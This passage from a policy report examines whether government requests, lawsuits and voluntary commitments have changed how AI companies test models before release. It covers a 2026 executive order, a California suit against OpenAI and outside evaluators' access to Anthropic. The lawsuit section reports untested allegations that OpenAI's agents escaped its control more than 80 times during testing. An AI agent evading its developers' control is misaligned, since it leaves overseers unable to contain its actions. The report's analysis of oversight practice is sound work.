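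The federal government has mostly asked companies to have their models evaluated rather than ordering them to. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets companies submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release (PPC Land, 2026). In August the White House declined to publish the evaluation framework it had just reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company has met the framework's standard.

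A government request can still have force. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* reported that officials had security concerns about GPT-5.6, and that companies were increasingly confused about what the government wanted to review. A head of safety can't plan three weeks of testing around a request that might come at any time or never.

### When a broken promise becomes a lawsuit

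On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents.

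No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices at issue.

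The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than AI safety frameworks. If it wins, breaking a voluntary promise about testing can have legal consequences. That should make companies more careful to keep their promises, but it may also lead their lawyers to prefer vague ones, because "We will hold 400 conversations before each release" is far easier to prove false in court than "we take testing seriously."

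### Has testing changed?

No published study appears to compare how much AI companies tested, or when, before and after a commitment or law took effect, but a few episodes allow a rough comparison.

METR's access to Anthropic has clearly grown. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. By October, METR staff had desks in Anthropic's building. Amodei's pledge presumably helped, but it can't have started the trend. METR must have begun its 11-week study of Anthropic's research by 20 August, before the pledge. Greater access for evaluators also doesn't mean that the company itself tests for longer or starts earlier.

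OpenAI's commitment to work with outside testers did not guarantee them much time. In a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed its work with METR, Apollo Research and other outside testers, and noted that it had invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. Two months later, people involved in its testing said they were getting only days. Both accounts can be true, because a company can keep a promise to involve outside testers however little time it gives them.

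Binding rules don't seem to work much better than voluntary ones, though the evidence is thin. The 2026 executive order closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week while the earlier requirement was in force. That requirement obliged developers of very large models to report test results to the government, but it set no minimum time for testing and may not have covered GPT-4o.

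Companies may also have shifted their attention towards the risks that their frameworks list. They adopted frameworks for catastrophic risks from 2023, and Reuel and colleagues found that the average quality of companies' reporting on social impacts fell over roughly the same years. The frameworks may not have caused the decline, since the mix of companies also changed.

Researchers could do better by measuring, for each release, the number of days between testers receiving the final model and the launch decision. They could then check whether this gap grew more after August 2026 for models covered by the EU's duties than for models just below the threshold. If it grew equally for both, something other than the law was probably responsible.

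### Capacity or minimum compliance?

Supporters of regulation argue that it creates the capacity to test. A company that expects a legal duty next year has to hire people, buy tools and decide who is in charge before the duty begins. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* recommends that policymakers use this effect. A duty also gives the head of safety a better argument in budget meetings, and developers have told researchers that regulation is one of the few things that reliably gets an evaluation run. Regulation could also support outside evaluators by requiring their services. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that these evaluators need a viable business model.

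Opponents expect companies to do the least that the law allows. The Chinese engineer whose employer aimed to be the second least compliant company described this, and the tester who worked through a government list of sensitive terms showed what such minimal testing can look like. The same review of industry practice warns against rules that emphasise procedure over substance. Paperwork also takes time away from testing. If the head of safety spends a week writing a report for regulators, the clinicians may get two weeks with the assistant instead of three.

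Both sides could be right about different companies. A law that requires a bias test will probably make a difference at a firm that has never run one, even if the firm runs it badly at first. It will do much less at a laboratory that already runs twenty evaluations but needs to run them earlier, with better precautions and someone ready to act on the results. To help that laboratory, a law would have to set a deadline for testing and let an inspector see the dated plan and the logs. Most of the rules adopted so far mainly call for companies to describe what they do.
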